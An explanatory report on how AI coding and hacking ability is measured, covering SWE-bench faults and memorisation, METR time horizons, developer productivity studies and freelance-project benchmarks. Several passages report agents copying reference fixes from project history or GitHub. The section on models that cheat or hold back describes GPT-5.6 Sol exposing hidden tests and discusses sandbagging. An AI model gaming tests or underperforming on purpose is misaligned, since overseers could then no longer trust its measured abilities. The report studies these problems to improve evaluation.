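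The best estimate of memorisation's effect on scores comes from disguising the projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, but kept the fault and the tests the same. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The agents also did more work, most of it to find their way around the code. One agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

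Disguised code might be harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would have been only about five tasks, and random variation could have hidden a drop that small. The control therefore supports the memory explanation but doesn't settle it. All four models were also well below the frontier.

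Agents can also look up the answer during the test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in some Verified runs, models found the developers' later fix in the project's stored history and copied it. In other tasks, the issue described the fix, including which files to change. On Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their new version of the benchmark removes the stored history and blocks internet access, but neither measure affects what a model learned in training.

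### A score above the ceiling

If a model can't fairly solve the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, the highest fair score on Verified is 83.6%, or 418 tasks. OpenAI did not audit those 418 for weak tests, but in each case either o3 solved the task consistently or the engineers found no serious fault in it. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so even if it solved all 418, it must also have passed about 52 of the faulty ones.

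Weak tests can't explain the excess, because they let wrong patches pass on tasks that a model could have solved fairly, and the ceiling already counts all of those tasks as solved. OpenAI's engineers may have been too strict, but even if a quarter of the 82 tasks were sound, the ceiling would rise only to about 88%.

A more likely explanation is that many faulty tasks are unfair but not impossible. A model might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or repair all of `nthroot_mod` when the instructions mention only one of its faults. Stronger models should do this more often. Results on Pro offer some support, since at least one system had solved 9 of the 27 tasks mentioned earlier before the team corrected their instructions.

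A model can also fill in a missing requirement from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests used a new Django setting, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the setting was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. A developer working from the issue alone could not have known this, because the setting did not exist yet.

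Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's answers for memorisation before publishing its score. A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised, looking for signs such as identical comments. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had produced a suspicious patch, and recalculated the scores at many levels of strictness. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and pointed to similar gains on private tests.

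This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. It may also explain the score above the ceiling, depending on which tasks Anthropic removed. On Verified, 8% to 15% is 40 to 75 tasks. If these were all among the 82 faulty ones, the fair ceiling for the remaining tasks would be between 91% and 98%, and a score of about 94% would be unsurprising. Memory would then be the likely explanation for the score above the original ceiling. If Anthropic's filter removed tasks at random, the ceiling would still be about 84%, and the model would have beaten it by ten points with patches that showed no sign of copying. Skilful guessing would then be the more likely explanation.

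Anthropic did not publish this comparison, but one detail suggests memorisation. The two older Claude models did worse on the suspicious tasks than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. The check may also miss partial memories. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the patch itself, and the result may not resemble the gold patch.

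On Pro, too, a model had already scored above the implied ceiling, though by a smaller margin. It reached 80.3%, while OpenAI's two reviews imply ceilings of about 75% and 77% when tasks with weak tests are left out. Guessing and memory may again be responsible, as may looking up fixes online.

Above about 84%, then, a higher score on Verified partly reflects how well a model guesses or remembers requirements that the task didn't state. This makes the rise from 80.9% to 93.9% hard to interpret, even though other tests also found Mythos Preview much stronger than earlier models.

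### What the faults do to the 49% of 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024, far below the ceiling, but the benchmark already contained the strict tests, which probably lowered its score. If none of the 245 tasks the model solved were among the 82 faulty ones, it solved 59% of the 418 fair tasks.

The 500 tasks included the weak tests too. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied scored about 58% on average, close enough to Claude's 49% for their error rate to be a reasonable guide. If 11% of Claude's passing patches were wrong, about 218 were right, or 44% of the 500 tasks.

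Applying both corrections gives 218 of 418, or 52%. Using the higher rejection rate from Yu and colleagues' *SWE-ABS* gives 47%. The two kinds of fault roughly cancel out, so the audits give little reason to think that faulty tests made the 49% figure seriously misleading.

Memorisation is harder to correct for. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed signs of having seen some of the benchmark's code. When Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mentioned a file, the model named the right file in 50% of Verified tasks, compared with 31% of newer tasks from the same projects. The losses of 6 to 14 points that Chen and colleagues measured were for later models, so they give only a rough idea of how much memorisation contributed to scores in 2024.

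However, memorisation is a poor explanation for the model's rise from 33.4% to 49% between June and October 2024, because exact recall seems to have barely changed. In the code-continuation test, the June version reproduced a changed passage in 12.1% of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, did so in 12.3%. Recall of file locations improved from 60% to 68%, though, so greater familiarity with the projects may have helped a little.

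The sharp increase in exact recall came afterwards, with Claude 4 Opus in May 2025. The best scores were still below the ceiling in February 2026. Copying fixes from a project's stored history is harder to date. Users reported this loophole in 2025, but the agent that scored 49% already had a command line, so it could have copied fixes this way too.

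## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

A percentage of tasks solved, such as a SWE-bench score, has a fixed maximum and doesn't show how demanding the tasks were. METR, a non-profit evaluator, instead measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need, which has no fixed maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

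### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR then runs the model six times on each task, within limits on tokens and time.

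Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's probability of completing it. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the α and β that best match the model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, because ten variations on one problem are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

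At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80%, the logarithm of the odds is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.386)/β. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.386/β), which depends only on how steep the curve is.

For example, METR originally put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The ratio of the two horizons is about 5.5, which makes β about 0.57 and, with t in minutes, α about 4.0. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Someone who needs 99% reliability could give it only tasks of up to about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

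The 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails more than an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So a user can't turn a 50% chance into near-certainty by running the model repeatedly. Something other than length must also explain why one two-hour task is easy for a model and another is impossible.

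### The results for software

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. It removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*). The first five rows of the table below come from this revision. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, and the one for Mythos Preview is from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

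| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
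| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

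By May 2026, the revised set also had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide for the same reason. To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model often fails. If it has only a few, one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours.

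METR has since added much longer tasks. Its newest results appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

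### The same method for hacking

AISI applies the method to a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It limits the agent to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

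In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months based on newer models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether these two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

A doubling time of d months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/d) over a year. The factor is 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a 16-minute horizon grows to 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it grows to about an hour and a half, then more than nine hours. A government planning two years ahead would therefore have prepared for attacks of very different difficulty depending on whether it used AISI's November estimate or the one from three months later.

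Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could solve half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours.

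An earlier study, Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), found much shorter horizons. Peters tested models on five existing benchmarks and found that the best model had a 50% horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, with the horizon doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Part of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed the single-shot format of the earlier tests among their limitations.

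| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 2025 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software, 2026 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software, 2026 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
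| Lyptus, hacking | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, hacking | up to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |

Three groups using different hacking tasks found recent doubling times of between 4.7 and 5.7 months, although the horizons they measured ranged from minutes to hours. The choice of tasks and test conditions seems to affect the growth rate much less than it affects the horizon. The uncertainty in the rate still matters, because small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in the horizon over a year or two.

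### Uncertain human times

The scale depends on how long people take to finish each task, and METR often has to estimate this. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, because it had no valid timings or too few successes. These include most of the long tasks, since METR timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter by recalculating the results under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times for all tasks were too high or too low by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons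 by 28% to 47%.

An error that changes all task times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If METR's testers were twice as fast as typical experts, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the ratio between this year's model and last year's would be correct. This largely answers one complaint in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

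That defence fails if the bias changes with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. If the strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and METR would be underestimating recent models and the speed of progress. Experts who overestimate how long very long tasks take would cause the opposite error.

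The time a task takes a human could also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all 26 systems and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

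This weakens the literal reading of the chart for models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons fall in or near the flat stretch, but it casts less doubt on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. The steady rise is therefore real, but the times assigned to points on it, such as "30 minutes", may not be right. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising smoothly with length for tasks longer than those in the set, where the newest models' horizons now fall.

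Outside software, the link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it can be much weaker. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the two showed little correlation.

### Token limits and missing failures

Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the newest models, because they succeed too often. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the data contain almost no failures from which to estimate the task length at which these models would start to fail often.

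Because of its token limit, AISI measures what a model can do on a small budget, while a well-funded attacker could spend far more. AISI itself allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the limit probably hides some of the growth in time horizons as well as lowering them.

According to a summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus reran the tasks that the model had failed, this time with ten million tokens. That increase would take ten months at the rate of progress Lyptus found. Some of it may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger token budget, because Lyptus did not rerun the tasks that the model had already solved.

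### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, which makes them fair to people and agents who have never seen them. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

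The difference grows with length, because long projects usually involve other people. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got normal feedback from a manager, or could even do the job entirely on its own. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks includes a continuing exchange with a person.

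The November 2026 update included some tasks that need judgement, and models that can finish a week of programming did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

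Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on research tasks that its own staff had given to agents, which puts that horizon at about 12 minutes.

Naam took the 26.7 hours, however, from a projection based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is reported to be a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% reliability, and its success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 36. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete. If one in four were impossible at every task length, even a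 perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and never reach 80% reliability. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set. Part of the gap may therefore have little to do with the agents' ability, but a factor of 36 is too large to dismiss, and a one-week horizon does not justify expecting an agent to replace a week of an employee's work.

### Extending the line

Each point on these charts is one model, and the recent trends depend on only a few of them. AISI therefore recalculated its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, which predates Mythos Preview, leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the trend, but this check can't show whether the trend will continue.

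Recent forecasts based on the trend have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra's central guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by November the best models were at about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer increase it as quickly. Other forecasters expect growth to accelerate, arguing that a system able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. METR accepts that argument but warns that the resulting dates depend heavily on how fast growth accelerates, and there is little data on that.

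### Models that cheat or hold back

All of these estimates assume that a success reflects ability and a failure reflects its absence. The first assumption did not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

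METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

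No scoring rule can solve this, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore make the horizon too short, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend would fail to detect a model that is well above it.

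METR has since used other methods as well as horizons. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it used five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With so few tasks, people can examine each attempt closely but can't draw a reliable curve.

The second assumption fails if a model deliberately does worse than it can. This may be especially likely in hacking tests, because they involve tasks a model might object to.

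Suppose a model that can complete half of the tasks of a certain length holds back and completes only 36%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, success falls by that much when tasks double in length. If the model held back to the same degree at every length, its measured horizon would be about half the true one, which would hide about four months of progress.

Holding back is also harder to detect than cheating, because a stolen answer leaves evidence in the record of what the agent did, while an abandoned solution can look like an ordinary mistake. Testers could give a model similar tasks under two descriptions, one harmless and one objectionable, and compare the results. But they would have to guess which descriptions make a model hold back, and a model that recognised both versions as tests might hold back equally on each. METR did see GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

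## Studies of programmers and real projects

SWE-bench requires a patch to pass tests, but a project's maintainers want more than that because they have to read the code, keep it consistent with the rest of the project and repair it years later. Since 2025, researchers have asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, timed programmers with and without AI, counted what developers produce after adopting AI, and given agents freelance projects that people had already done for pay.

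### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches; the oldest was the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

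Nearly all of these patches had passed the automatic tests. The researchers assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are more common, but it focused on the tasks hardest for models, and the 31 patches were not a random sample.

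Reviewers also disagree with one another, so some rejections are weak evidence about a patch's quality. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, so METR divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

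The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. On these averages, maintainers would not merge a little over 40% of the passing patches, a share that METR describes as "roughly half".

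The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It is large on any of these figures, but its exact size shouldn't be applied to other projects.

Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

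The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The review was lenient in one respect, because maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests. The study shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how many issues an agent could close without help, but it did not test how many an agent could close with a few comments from a reviewer.

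It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, but among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The effect on time horizons is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions.

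### Timing programmers with and without AI

A year earlier, METR had tested whether AI helped people who were free to correct it. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a result METR restated in 2026. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. At the time, the best agents could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

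The slowdown result applies to the tools of early 2025. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models needed much less guidance, and that anyone citing the result three months on would be mistaken. The gap between developers' estimates and their recorded times is still relevant, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on programmers' own estimates. When METR surveyed people in 2026 about the speed and value they gained from AI, it called surveys "flawed but useful" and warned that respondents struggle with such questions.

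METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data a poor guide to the true effect. Bowley wrote to correct posts that had presented the result as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

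The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer said he or she avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

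A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save half an hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, which is 27.5% of the total time. If the developer submits only the seven tasks with small savings, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data provide very little evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. That is well short of a doubling, though the trial may have missed the heaviest users. Some selection also occurred in the 2025 trial, where a participant held back important or daunting tasks,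 so the original slowdown may not have applied to all of the developers' work either.

### A company that doubled its output

Studies that use records of ordinary work don't have to persuade developers to give up AI, but they lack random assignment of the tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

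The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use did not change that month. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, including those who did not use AI, and could reflect better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

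Even the lower end is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, found average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods miss gains that grow with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because more productive developers use AI more.

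Engineers under pressure to double a count do not appear to have simply split the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the added work included many new features and bug fixes. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may partly explain why METR's developers, who worked on established open-source projects, had gained nothing from AI in early 2025.

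The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. The number per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total output grew faster. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence about slower damage, because many defects never lead to a reversal and reversals are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

People were also checking less of the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

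The evidence on review in open-source AI projects is less clear. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may be due to a small number of people who submit many AI-written changes.

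### From more code to more released software

Further stages separate a merged pull request from a program that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through those stages. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what happened next. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method didn't find effects where there should be none.

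The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Outcome | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
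| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code makes up poorly for a shortage of people to review and release it. If both inputs had equal weight, the formula for one stage would be

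Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the earlier stage, H is human effort, Y is the result, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X would raise it by only 26%, because human effort would then set the limit.

Some of the fall from lines to releases may simply come from how output is counted. An agent can produce long-winded code, and a developer can split the same work into more commits, so the first rows of the table probably exaggerate the gain in useful work. A release can also contain more than it used to, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how much more software people got.

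To see whether anyone used the extra software, the researchers looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new applications rose on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any. More of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The applications may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much professional programming.

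### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a brief, any files the freelancer received, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

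Only three of the index's 23 categories come from Upwork's software group: web development, game development, and web and mobile design. Most of the others involve video, 3D models, architecture, audio or graphics. The researchers left out back-end, desktop and mobile development because evaluators could not easily judge the results in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the index as a test of non-coding work. One of the software projects asks for a browser game in which players merge falling objects, with music, sound effects and controls that work on a phone. In 2025, agents tended to write web games that ran but looked amateurish, but they did well on interactive charts, which need little besides code.

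The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3%, or 99 projects, for the new model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, succeeded on 17.9%.

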